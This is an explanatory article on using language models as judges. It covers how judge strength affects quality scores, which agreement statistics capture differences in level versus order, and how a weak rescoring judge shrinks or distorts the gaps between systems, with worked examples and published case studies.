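# Strong judge panels and weak judge models: how the strength of a judge changes quality scores, and how far judges agree

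## What a model judge does, and how agreement between judges is measured

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score or compare *artifacts*, meaning pieces of work such as reports, programs, figures, research proposals or long answers. Researchers usually call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, calls it the prevailing way of rating in both commercial and academic benchmarks.

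Many evaluations use both strong and weak judges. A panel of several highly capable models, usually from different developers, scores most of the work, and one smaller, cheaper or older model scores the same work again. Readers then have two scores for the same artifact and have to decide what the gap means. To do that, they need to know how a judge arrives at a score and which agreement statistic would show the kind of gap they care about.

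### Why open-ended work needs a judge

A multiple-choice test doesn't need a model judge, because a program can check each answer against a key. Automatic scoring of free text used to rely on metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. These metrics take little compute, but Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *From Generation to Judgment* that they perform poorly on open-ended work. Two good research proposals on the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, and a bad summary can copy half its words from a good one.

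People can act as judges, but they can be expensive. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for an expert oncologist, on tasks that can each take hours.

In the best-known early test of model judges, Zheng and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn chat questions, and reported that GPT-4's verdicts matched human preferences in over 80% of cases. That result did a lot to spread their use. But it concerns short chat answers and a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about how a current judge handles a long technical report.

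### One judging call, from artifact to score

Suppose the artifact is a research report. The evaluator needs a description of the task that the report had to fulfil, and a *rubric*, meaning the written criteria that the judge should apply. A script joins task, report and instructions into one prompt. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) writes the call as

$$J \leftarrow \mathrm{LLM}(p \oplus r \oplus q),$$

where $p$ is the task, $r$ the response (or responses) under judgment, $q$ the instruction to act as a judge, and $\oplus$ whatever formatting glues them together. $J$ is the verdict, and at this stage it is only text.

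*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt template. It describes the model as an expert evaluator and includes the question, the response, and instructions to reason step by step before giving an integer score from 1 to 10 on helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Code called a parser then extracts the score and either discards or stores the reasoning.

The way verdicts are parsed can bias a comparison between strong and weak judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that locally run models often left out the braces that the verdict format required, so the prompt for those models had to drop them. An evaluator must retry an unreadable verdict, discard it or assign it a value. If the pipeline counts it as zero, a judge with poor formatting will appear to score more harshly than it does.

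Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, describe a complete call for a simple task, in which the judge compares an answer with a reference answer. The judge returns 0 for no alignment, 2 for partial and 4 for exact. The pipeline runs two prompts that present the two answers in different orders, divides each verdict by 4, and averages:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{S_1}{4} + \tfrac{S_2}{4}\right).$$

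If one order yields a 4 and the other a 2, the answer scores 0.75, although no judge gave it that score. The score depends on the scale and the averaging rule as well as the model's judgment, so any of these may explain why two pipelines disagree.

### Pointwise, pairwise, and what the rubric asks for

In the example above, the judge gives one artifact at a time an absolute score, which is *pointwise* judging. In *pairwise* judging, the prompt contains two artifacts, and the judge picks the better one or declares a tie. Judges can also compare more than two artifacts at once. Pairwise verdicts rank artifacts without measuring how good each one is, so a terrible report can win if the other is worse.

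In pairwise judging, the verdict can also depend on which artifact comes first in the prompt. The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues proposed and Li and colleagues describe, is to call the judge twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the winner changes.

Scoring outputs individually and comparing them in pairs don't always give the same result. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, warns that a judge may give one output a 5 and another a 4, yet not prefer the first when it sees them side by side. Pairwise preferences can also be circular, with A preferred over B, B over C and C over A. A ranking based on scores therefore measures something different from a ranking based on pairwise comparisons, even when the same model is the judge.

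Rubrics differ as well. One kind asks for a single overall grade and leaves the weighing to the judge. Another splits the work into yes/no criteria, each with a weight, and lets arithmetic produce the grade:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k y_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad y_k \in \{0,1\}.$$

The yes/no version shows where points were gained or lost. It also leaves the judge less freedom to be generous or harsh, though someone still has to decide how clear a method section must be to count as "clear". An overall grade can reflect a flaw that the rubric's author didn't think of. Rubrics that score each aspect separately fall between these two. Li and colleagues describe getting an overall score from them either by averaging the aspect scores or by letting the judge consult those scores before giving one overall verdict.

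Two judges can give the same total score while disagreeing on every criterion. Suppose three criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2. If one judge answers yes only to the first and another answers yes only to the other two, both totals are 0.5.

### Three things people mean by a "strong" judge

A "strong" judge can mean a model with many parameters or one that is generally capable, as shown by its results on reasoning, coding or knowledge tests. It can also mean a model that judges accurately, as shown by comparing its verdicts with human ratings or known correct answers. People often use these meanings interchangeably, mostly because the three qualities often occur together.

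Han and colleagues ran 54 models as judges on 1,994 question-answering items and correlated each model's scores with the average score from three human annotators. Larger models did not always have higher correlations. Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, reached 0.818, the same as GPT-4o. Llama 3 70B had the highest correlation, 0.880, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.862. The chat version of GPT-5 reached 0.809.

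The table shows that a model's parameter count or reputation is no substitute for measuring how well it judges the task at hand. It doesn't show that small models judge as well as big ones in general. The gaps are a few hundredths, and the judges had a reference answer, so most of the hard thinking was already done. A judge of a research proposal has no reference answer and needs to spot the problems itself. All the models are also from 2025 or earlier.

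A judge's accuracy is always measured against some reference, so it depends on which reference is used. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 open-weight models, with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, rate 1,600 news summaries that eight people had also rated. The rank correlation between the models' and the humans' estimates of summary quality was 0.371. Dropping every judge below seven billion parameters raised it only to 0.408. When the remaining judges were compared with just the three expert raters, leaving out the five crowd workers, it rose to 0.688. On this evidence, the choice of human raters mattered far more than the size of the judges. A capable judge that notices real faults missed by hurried annotators will look worse in such a comparison than it is.

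### Level and order

Two judges can differ in how high their scores are (*level*) and in how they rank the artifacts (*order*). A judge who scores lower than others on the same artifacts is more *severe*; the opposite is lenient. Cong and colleagues use a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model, which treats severity as a quantity to estimate:

$$\ln\left(\frac{p_{c+1}}{p_c}\right) = \text{quality}_i - \text{severity}_r - \text{strictness}_d - \text{step}_c.$$

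The left side of the equation is the log-odds that rater $r$ gives summary $i$ a score of $c+1$ rather than $c$ on dimension $d$, such as coherence. These log-odds rise with the summary's quality and fall with the rater's severity, the dimension's strictness, and the difficulty of the step from $c$ to $c+1$.

If two judges differ only in severity, they rank artifacts in the same order. A judge may also lack *resolution*, the ability to give different scores to artifacts of different quality. A judge that gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8 has little resolution, whatever its average score.

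Whether judges need to agree on the level of their scores depends on how the scores are used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of human raters, explains that researchers need raters who agree on order to pick the highest-rated faces, but raters who agree on the score itself to pick all faces above a preset score. Likewise, a lenient judge can be used to rank reports on a leaderboard, provided it scores all of them, but not to decide which reports reach a pass mark.

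### The agreement statistics

Unell and colleagues define the reliability of a judge as a function that takes pairs of scores and returns one number. The definition leaves open which function to use, and the candidates behave very differently. For example, a strong judge might give four artifacts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, while a weak judge gives the same artifacts 2, 3, 4, 5.

*Exact agreement*, $P_o$, is the share of artifacts on which both judges give the same score. Here it is 0. A related measure, the mean absolute difference between the judges' scores, is 1 point.

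*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach by luck if each kept its own habits but scored at random:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k},$$

where $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of artifacts to which each judge gives score $k$. Both judges use 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so $P_e = 3 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 0.1875$ and $\kappa = -0.1875/0.8125 \approx -0.23$. Plain kappa treats a miss by one point exactly like a miss by four, which makes it a poor fit for graded scores.

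*Quadratic-weighted kappa* repairs that by charging each disagreement the square of its size:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}.$$

$O_{ij}$ is the observed share of artifacts that one judge scores $i$ and the other scores $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. The observed average squared difference is 1 and the expected one is 3.5, so $\kappa_w \approx 0.71$.

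*Krippendorff's alpha* has the same shape,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

with $D_o$ the observed disagreement within artifacts and $D_e$ the disagreement between scores drawn at random from the whole pool. The user picks the distance; for interval data it is the squared difference. The pool here is 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, any two of its members differ by a mean square of $24/7 \approx 3.43$, and $\alpha = 1 - 1/3.43 \approx 0.71$. Alpha's great practical merit is that it accepts any number of judges and tolerates missing scores. *Rating Roulette* (2025) prefers it for those reasons, and also applies it to repeated runs of one judge, as a measure of how well a model agrees with itself.

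The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) starts from a model of where scores come from. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* writes it as $x_{ij} = \mu + s_i + r_j + e_{ij}$: an overall mean, something due to the artifact, something due to the judge, and a remainder. The ICC is the share of variance that comes from the artifacts. It has a consistency form, which leaves the judges' offsets $r_j$ out of the total, and an absolute-agreement form, which includes them:

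$$\mathrm{ICC}(C,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (m-1)MS_E},$$

$$\mathrm{ICC}(A,1) = \frac{MS_R - MS_E}{MS_R + (m-1)MS_E + \frac{m}{n}(MS_C - MS_E)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of artifacts, $m$ is the number of judges, and $MS_R$, $MS_C$ and $MS_E$ are the mean squares for artifacts, judges and the remainder. In the example the mean squares are 3.33, 2 and 0, so consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is about 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend reporting both whenever they differ, because a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value indicates systematic bias between raters. The formula is worth checking as well as the name, because the two may not match. *DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for data-visualisation agents, names the absolute-agreement coefficient, ICC(A,1), but prints the consistency formula, whose value does not change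 when one judge is uniformly more lenient.

The remaining statistics use ranks only. *Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, and without ties it reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between an artifact's two ranks. *Kendall's tau* counts pairs of artifacts. With $C$ pairs in the same order for both judges and $D$ in opposite orders,

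$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

and a variant, $\tau_b$, adjusts for ties. *Kendall's W* extends the idea to $m$ judges. Add up the ranks that each artifact receives, call the sum $R_i$, and compute

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}.$$

All of these equal 1 in the example.

Random rankings by $m$ judges give an average W of $1/m$, as *GYROval* (2026) explains, although textbook descriptions, such as the one in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025), equate random rankings with 0. A W of 0.51 is therefore well above chance for four judges but barely above it for two. The conversion $\bar\rho = (mW-1)/(m-1)$ turns W into the average Spearman correlation between pairs of judges, which is easier to interpret. For three judges, a W of 0.69 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.54.

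The table compares the weak judge from the example with another judge that gives scores of 2, 1, 4 and 3. The second judge has the same average as the strong judge but swaps neighbouring scores.

| Statistic | Weak judge gives 2, 3, 4, 5 | Weak judge gives 2, 1, 4, 3 | Does a constant shift in level change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cohen's kappa, plain | −0.23 | −0.33 | Yes |
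| Cohen's kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval | 0.71 | 0.65 | Yes |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.67 | Yes |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 0.60 | No |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.60 | No |
| Kendall's tau | 1.00 | 0.33 | No |
| Kendall's W | 1.00 | 0.80 | No |

In the alpha row, a judge with perfect order and a one-point offset gets 0.71, and a judge with the right average but a muddled order gets 0.65. Subtracting a point corrects the offset, but no adjustment of the scale can correct the order. Alpha alone barely distinguishes these two faults, but adding a rank correlation makes the difference clear.

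Rank statistics have the opposite problem, since they can show high agreement even when one judge is consistently harsher than another. *MIRAGE* (2025) uses Kendall's W for its three judges because it allows for their different scoring scales. This is reasonable, but it means W could not have revealed a difference in severity. Han and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge who always scores 0.3 points below the humans, with a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, therefore reports several statistics, including the mean absolute error and a separate kappa for the pass/fail line.

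Chance-corrected statistics also depend on the spread of the artifacts. If the one-point offset stays the same but the strong judge gives 3, 3, 4, 4 and the weak judge 4, 4, 5, 5, alpha falls from 0.71 to 0.125 because the artifacts are more alike, even though the judges behave as before. There is a similar effect when one label is rare. If two safety judges each flag 5 artifacts out of 100, and never the same ones, they agree on 90% of the artifacts and kappa is about −0.05. A low kappa is appropriate here, since the judges share no flags. But a rare label can also lower kappa and alpha when judges agree on nearly every artifact, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to them.

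All this makes fixed thresholds suspect. Under the most popular ones, by Landis and Koch, a kappa above 0.61 is "substantial", but Caban argues that these thresholds have no special authority for AI evaluation. He proposes minimum alphas of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that determine whether a system is deployed. The weak judge in the example would pass the 0.70 threshold even though it never gave the same score as the strong judge.

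The right statistic also depends on the design. Cohen's kappa fits two fixed judges who score every item. For a panel, Caban recommends Fleiss' kappa (a version for three or more raters) when the labels are plain categories, and alpha when they are graded. Some panels instead average a two-judge statistic, as *ValueBlindBench* (2026) does with quadratic-weighted kappa for each pair of its three judge families. Caban also surveyed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected agreement figure. He picked the papers to cover known kinds of failure, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field, but it does mean that readers will often have to work out for themselves what an "agreement" figure measured.

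### Why systems can line up when single artifacts don't

Evaluators mostly want to rank systems, and a system's score is an average over many artifacts. Averaging changes the picture a great deal. Suppose that each score is the sum of the system's general quality, with variance $\sigma_S^2$ across systems, the individual artifact's departure from it, with variance $\sigma_A^2$, and the judge's error, with variance $\sigma_E^2$ and independent from one judge and artifact to the next. The correlation between two judges on single artifacts is then

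$$r_{\text{artifact}} = \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_A^2}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2},$$

and on system averages over $K$ artifacts it is

$$r_{\text{system}} = \frac{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_A^2/K}{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_E^2/K}.$$

Suppose the variance is 0.25 between systems, 0.25 between artifacts from the same system, and 1 for each judge's error. Two judges' scores for single artifacts then correlate at only 0.33, which is poor. Their average scores for each system, taken over 100 artifacts, correlate at 0.96, because averaging shrinks the judges' errors while preserving the differences between systems.

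Averaging helps only if the systems differ enough and the judge's errors are independent across artifacts. If $\sigma_S^2$ is only 0.0025, as might happen among several versions of one model, the system-level correlation drops back to 0.33, even with 100 artifacts per system. If a judge scores one system's house style too highly, that error repeats in every artifact from that system, and averaging doesn't remove it. A ranking of very few systems is also weak evidence, since two judges who ranked four systems at random would produce the same order one time in 24.

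An agreement figure should be reported with the unit it was measured on. *DV-World* measures agreement separately on individual rubric items, on each task's total score and on the ranking of the agents. Judges may disagree about single reports and still produce a reliable ranking, so good agreement on the ranking is not enough reason to trust the score of a particular report.

### Agreement is not accuracy

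Two judges who each get a yes/no question right 70% of the time will agree on 58% of the questions if their errors are independent (both right on 49%, both wrong on 9%). If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every question but are still right only 70% of the time. The degree to which two judges tend to be wrong on the same items is their *error correlation*. A higher error correlation raises agreement without making either judge more accurate. Language models learn from overlapping text, so a low error correlation between them is not a safe assumption.

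Caban makes the same point about distorted inputs. He considers agents that serve simulated customers, where the simulation misrepresents speakers of African American Vernacular English. A panel of judges could agree perfectly on the agents' scores even though the scores measure the wrong thing.

Judges can be compared with an outside standard, usually human ratings, but humans disagree too. In Han and colleagues' data, the average kappa between two human annotators was 0.801. Four of the 54 models agreed with the humans noticeably better than the humans agreed with one another. Han and colleagues leave open whether these models were more reliable or oversimplified difficult cases, and the agreement figures cannot show which. *BenGER* treats the reliability of its human reviewers as the ceiling for interpreting any judge's figures.

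Model judges can agree well with humans on average and still disagree with them about which cases are hard to judge. After fitting their statistical model, Cong and colleagues calculated how far the ratings of each summary, on each dimension, differed from the model's predictions. A large gap marks a case that raters found hard to judge consistently. The human and model panels hardly agreed on which cases were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.089 across 6,400 cases. On the factual consistency of a summary with its source, 74.7% of cases counted as hard for the models and 50.8% for the humans. Someone who used these judges to rank summaries would get a moderately human-like order but have very little idea which scores to double-check.

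## Why one rescore goes to a weak judge

A strong panel supplies the main scores, and one weak model rescores the same work. Nobody reruns the systems under test, so any change in the results comes from the judge models, their prompts and settings, or chance variation between judging runs. A second strong judge could serve the same purpose, but evaluators have several reasons to pick a weak one, and these support quite different conclusions.

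### Reasons for choosing a weak judge

*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design, although its main scores come from a single strong judge rather than a panel. In this published evaluation, AI agents rebuilt 1,000 figures from scientific papers as editable PowerPoint slides. The agents ran in ten configurations, each combining a model, a workflow and a *harness* (the software that gives the model its tools), and produced 10,000 slides. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored every slide out of 100 in three runs. Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters and publicly available weights, then scored all the slides three more times with the same rubric.

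Fan and colleagues mainly wanted to rule out favouritism. GPT-5.4 belongs to the same family as GPT-5.5, which took the top four places, and earlier research had found that language models favour their own output. No Qwen model was in the contest. If GPT-5.5 had led only because of favouritism, its lead should have shrunk or disappeared when Qwen did the scoring. The lead held, which is good evidence against favouritism, but not against a fault that both judges share.

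This argument requires only that the judge come from an outside family, and a strong judge would be better than a weak one. But few families produce the strongest models, and an evaluation of leading systems will often include most of those families. The remaining outside judge may well be a smaller model.

A more general reason is to test whether a finding depends on the choice of judges. The panel's judges may all interpret the rubric oddly or favor long reports, and a finding that depends on such a bias may disappear when a very different judge rescores the reports. The test is more useful the more the second judge's errors differ from the panel's, but a difference in strength doesn't guarantee different errors.

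An openly available judge also lets other people repeat the scoring. Fan and colleagues fixed GPT-5.4 to a dated version, but outsiders can use that version only while OpenAI offers it. Anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, check the published scores and score new systems later. The repeated scores can still be wrong, because the judge may make the same mistake each time. Developers can also use an open judge as a training reward, which changes what its scores mean.

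A single weak judge is also usually cheaper than a panel. On ReFigBench, a panel of three models with three runs each would need 90,000 judging calls. A single model would need 30,000, and a small one usually costs less per call. The saving may allow the evaluator to rescore everything instead of a sample, or to repeat the scoring. Repeats help a little. When Fan and colleagues averaged three GPT-5.4 runs, agreement with people's choices between pairs of slides rose from 72.4% to 75.1%. But averaging reduces only chance variation, so it won't correct a judge that always misses reversed arrows.

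If a benchmark has been running for some time, its older results probably come from a judge that now counts as weak. If the evaluator switches to a strong panel, a new system's score may differ from the old ones because of the work or because of the judge. Rescoring the new artifacts with the old judge removes that doubt, provided the model version, prompt and parser are unchanged, but it doesn't make the old scores right. An old or lenient judge can also give scores so close to the maximum that they leave little room to show improvement. Qwen gave the best ReFigBench configuration 91.5 points and GPT-5.4 gave it 77.4, so a better system could gain far fewer points under Qwen.

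In some studies, the evaluator wants to examine the judge's weakness. People or smaller models may have to check the work of systems more capable than they are. A weak judge is a cheap stand-in for such an overseer, and the artifacts it scores far higher than the panel does are a good place to look for faults that a less able checker misses. This is only a rough guide, because the panel makes mistakes too. A weak model is also a doubtful substitute for a person, because humans and models agreed so little on the difficult cases in Cong and colleagues' data.

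### How a weak judge shrinks a difference

Take a rubric of yes/no criteria, and let $p$ be the share of criteria that a system's artifacts truly meet. The judge's *sensitivity*, $Se$, is the probability that it answers yes when a criterion is met. Its *specificity*, $Sp$, is the probability that it answers no when a criterion is not met. The judge's yes answers include correct ones and false ones, so the measured share is

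$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp) = (1-Sp) + p\,(Se+Sp-1).$$

Now subtract the measured share of system B from that of system A. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both, the first term cancels:

$$q_A - q_B = (p_A - p_B)(Se + Sp - 1).$$

Suppose system A meets 70% of the criteria and system B meets 60%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, so it passes 95% of the criteria that are met and 30% of those that are not. System A then scores $0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.30 = 75.5\%$, and system B scores $0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.30 = 69\%$. Both scores are too high, and the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 6.5.

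A harsh judge can shrink the gap just as much. If we swap the two rates, so that sensitivity is 0.70 and specificity is 0.95, the systems score 50.5% and 44%. The gap is again 6.5 points, but both scores are far too low. We therefore can't tell from whether scores rise or fall how much of its ability to tell systems apart the judge has lost. If a judge answers at random, $Se + Sp = 1$ and the measured gap is zero, whatever the true gap is.

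The panel also makes errors, so the gap it measures is not the true gap. If the panel's factor is 0.85 and the weak judge's is 0.65, the weak judge's gap will be $0.65/0.85$, or about 76%, of the panel's.

*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) reports a rescore with much the same pattern. Some image generators write a short passage of reasoning before they draw. Xu and colleagues replaced that passage with other texts and measured the effect on the image, using 215 prompts that describe something without naming it. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that can read images, scored each image 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the intended subject. Qwen2.5-VL-7B then rescored all 3,110 images with the same scoring prompt.

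The two judges gave the same score to 67.4% of the images and were within one point of each other on 96.8%. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.685. The second judge was more lenient, with a mean score of 1.449 against 1.150, and its scores mostly differed less between kinds of text. The table gives the average gain in score over images that the generator drew without a passage.

| Text before drawing | Gain, Qwen3-VL-8B | Gain, Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
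|---|---|---|
| Padding with no useful content | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Short name from another model | +0.18 | +0.15 |
| One sentence from another model | +0.34 | +0.28 |
| The generator's own reasoning | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| The benchmark's own description | +0.64 | +0.53 |

Xu and colleagues put the typical reduction at about a sixth, and the ranking of the kinds of text did not change. The yes/no formula doesn't strictly apply to a three-point scale, but it would lead one to expect a higher level with smaller gaps. The test is also mild, because both judges are Qwen models of similar size and neither is strong by current standards.

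### When error rates differ between systems

The cancellation in the formula depends on the judge making errors at the same rate for both systems. Suppose system B writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts more of its failures. If specificity for B is 0.50 instead of 0.70, B's score rises from 69% to 77%, ahead of A's 75.5%, even though B is the weaker system. Unequal error rates can also create a gap between equally good systems. If both met 60% of the criteria, they would score 69% and 77%.

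The order can reverse even when the judge treats both systems alike on every criterion. For example, half of the rubric might concern formatting, which a weak judge assesses well (factor 0.9), and half the soundness of the reasoning, which it assesses badly (factor 0.2). System A meets 80% of the formatting criteria and 40% of the reasoning criteria, or 60% overall. System B meets 60% and 70%, or 65% overall. The weak judge shrinks A's 20-point lead in formatting to 18 points and B's 30-point lead in reasoning to 6. Averaging the two halves gives A a 6-point lead, although it should trail by 5.

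This is a realistic worry for long reports, because checking the layout takes much less skill than checking an argument. Comparing the judges' scores on each criterion would expose the problem, but comparing their total scores would not.

A small human check can miss errors that differ between conditions. Xu and colleagues had four people label 168 images and found no significant sign that Qwen3-VL-8B favoured any of the eight conditions. But with only 21 images per condition, the test couldn't detect a bias below about 0.45 points on the three-point scale. They then had two people rate images for 40 new prompts under four conditions. Compared with the human ratings, the model had overstated one difference between conditions by about 0.35 points, which was small enough for the first test to miss.

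### When a weak judge can still recover a ranking

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, ask when judge scores alone are enough to recover the true order of systems, assuming unlimited data. They call a judge's behaviour constant if its error rates are the same for every system. For a two-level scale, such as yes/no, they prove that one judge with constant behaviour is enough if it does better than chance, even when its error rates are unknown.

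The proof can be pictured as two points on a line: the rate at which the judge passes bad work and the rate at which it passes good work. Every system's measured score lies between them, and a system with more good work lies closer to the second point. With a weaker judge, the points are closer together, but the systems stay in the same order. If a judge treats its own answers differently from other systems' answers, the ranking can still be recovered in principle, but only with at least two judges and four systems.

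With three or more levels, constant behaviour is no longer enough. Suppose system A always produces work that deserves a 2, while 40% of system B's work deserves a 1 and 60% deserves a 3. B has the higher true average, 2.2 against 2.0. A weak judge then scores both systems, with the same habits for each:

| True score | Judge gives 1 | Judge gives 2 | Judge gives 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
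| 2 | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 90% |

This judge can spot bad work but barely separates acceptable work from good work. It gives A an average of 2.8 and B an average of 2.22, even though A's work is worse. More data wouldn't help, because a perfect judge would produce exactly the same scores if A's work were 20% twos and 80% threes, and B's were 32% ones, 14% twos and 54% threes. Telling whether A or B is better takes outside information, such as some human labels or a well-founded belief about the judge.

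So a weak judge is easier to justify on a yes/no rubric than on a scale from 1 to 10, although its error rate can still differ between criteria, as with formatting and reasoning above.

Vossler and colleagues also tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which they chose because they are imperfect judges. These judges scored 19 models without seeing the correct answers. Scores from a single judge had a rank correlation with the true order of 0.87 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.86 on MMLU Pro, a broader multiple-choice test. The correlation was 0.73 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems scored on a three-level scale. The true order for Omni-MATH is less certain because it came from the same kind of judge with a reference solution in the prompt.

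The weak judges ranked the systems fairly well, but this doesn't show that their error rates were constant across systems. When Vossler and colleagues allowed error rates to vary strongly between systems, the estimated GPQA ranking hardly changed. The new MMLU Pro ranking correlated with the original at only 0.77, even though answers on that benchmark are either right or wrong. Two-level scoring doesn't protect a ranking when the judge's error rates may differ between systems and the systems are close together.

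Ordinary confidence intervals leave out this uncertainty. Vossler and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for each model's rank by resampling the questions, a method called the bootstrap. The intervals contained the true rank only 56% of the time on GPQA and 37% on Omni-MATH. A ranking from a weak rescore can therefore be much less certain than its error bars indicate.

### Survival and disappearance are unequal evidence

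Suppose the panel rates A above B, and the evaluator checks whether the weak judge also gives A a statistically significant advantage. In the earlier example, with 300 independent yes/no verdicts for each system, a perfect judge's expected gap is 10 points with a standard error of 3.9. That is about 2.6 standard errors, which passes the usual threshold of 1.96. The weak judge's expected gap is 6.5 points with a standard error of 3.6, or only 1.8 standard errors. It would need about twice as many verdicts to detect the difference as reliably as the perfect judge.

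At 300 verdicts, the weak judge would confirm this real difference about 43% of the time. If the two systems were equally good and the judge favored neither, it would still show a significant advantage for A about 2.5% of the time. An evaluator who starts with even odds that the 10-point difference is real should therefore be about 95% confident in it if the rescore confirms it. If the rescore doesn't confirm it, confidence should fall only to about 37%, because the weak judge may have missed a real difference.

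That calculation assumes that the panel's errors are unrelated to the weak judge's. Suppose half of all false findings come from a bias that both share, and that these findings survive as often as real ones. Survival then raises the evaluator's confidence in a finding from 50% to only about 65%. Adding more artifacts doesn't fix this, because the effect of a shared bias becomes easier to detect with more data and looks more like a real effect.

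The image study has examples of both outcomes. Xu and colleagues tested two further image-generation systems to see whether one sentence from an unrelated model helped more than the generator's own plan. Under the first judge, the sentence led by 0.13 points on one system and 0.11 on the other, with standard errors of 0.06 and 0.05. Under the second judge, the leads fell to 0.00 and 0.05. A uniform reduction by a sixth would have left leads of about 0.11 and 0.09, so blurring alone is a poor explanation for the fall to 0.00. The second judge scored images made from the sentence about 0.15 points lower than the first judge did, but scored those made from the generator's own plan almost the same. Xu and colleagues dropped their claim that the sentence was better and now claim only that it does at least as well.

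Another difference held up in the rescore but not in human ratings. On the main generator, the first judge scored the benchmark's own description 0.24 points higher than the generator's reasoning, and the second judge's averages imply a lead of about 0.23. On the 40 prompts that two people rated, the lead was 0.38 in the first judge's scores and 0.03 in the human ratings, with a standard error of 0.11 for each. The two judges were closely related, and the human ratings didn't support the lead they agreed on. Forty prompts and two raters are a small sample, but this result is a good reason to choose a second judge that differs from the first in more than size.

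### A stable ranking can hide changed findings

On ReFigBench, the rescore appears to confirm the ranking almost perfectly. Fan and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.988 and a Kendall's tau of 0.956 between the rankings from GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B. The judges disagreed on the order of only one of the 45 pairs among the ten configurations, and Qwen gave the two configurations in that pair almost identical scores. Qwen scored every configuration 6 to 14 points higher than GPT-5.4 did.

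Qwen's leniency did not compress the scores. The configuration that GPT-5.4 ranked first beat the one it ranked last by 16.5 points under GPT-5.4 and by 21.7 under Qwen. The shrinkage formula applies to yes/no verdicts, and on a 100-point scale a judge can spread its scores more widely without being better at telling good work from bad. It is also uncertain whether Qwen was the worse judge here, because Fan and colleagues compared only GPT-5.4's scores with human choices between slides.

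Fan and colleagues describe their primary quantity as the effect of a workflow, meaning how much the score changes when a model uses a specialised set of PowerPoint tools instead of writing the slide directly in code. The table shows this effect for each judge, calculated from the judge's average over three runs. The last column gives the difference in human Elo rating, a scale that summarises which slides people preferred in blind comparisons.

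| Model and harness | Effect under GPT-5.4 | Effect under Qwen3.6-27B | Difference in human Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +3.4 | +5.6 | +159 |
| GPT-5.5 in Claude Code | −2.0 | −2.1 | −30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | −3.2 | −2.2 | +2 |
| MiniMax-M3 in Claude Code | 0.0 | +4.5 | +47 |
| MiMo-v2.5 in Claude Code | −2.4 | +0.1 | +40 |

Three effects keep their direction. Under GPT-5.4's scoring, MiniMax-M3 did not benefit from the specialised tools, but it gained 3.7 to 5.3 points in each of Qwen's runs. For MiMo-v2.5, a clear loss disappeared. These changes barely affect the rank correlation because the two versions of each model are next to each other in the ranking anyway.

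People preferred the specialised version in both of these cases, so Qwen was closer to them than GPT-5.4 was, but it may not have followed the rubric better. The specialised tools usually produced slides without *native connectors*, the lines that stay attached when someone moves a box. The rubric penalises the loss of these connectors, but Fan and colleagues think the human raters mostly rewarded how the slides looked.

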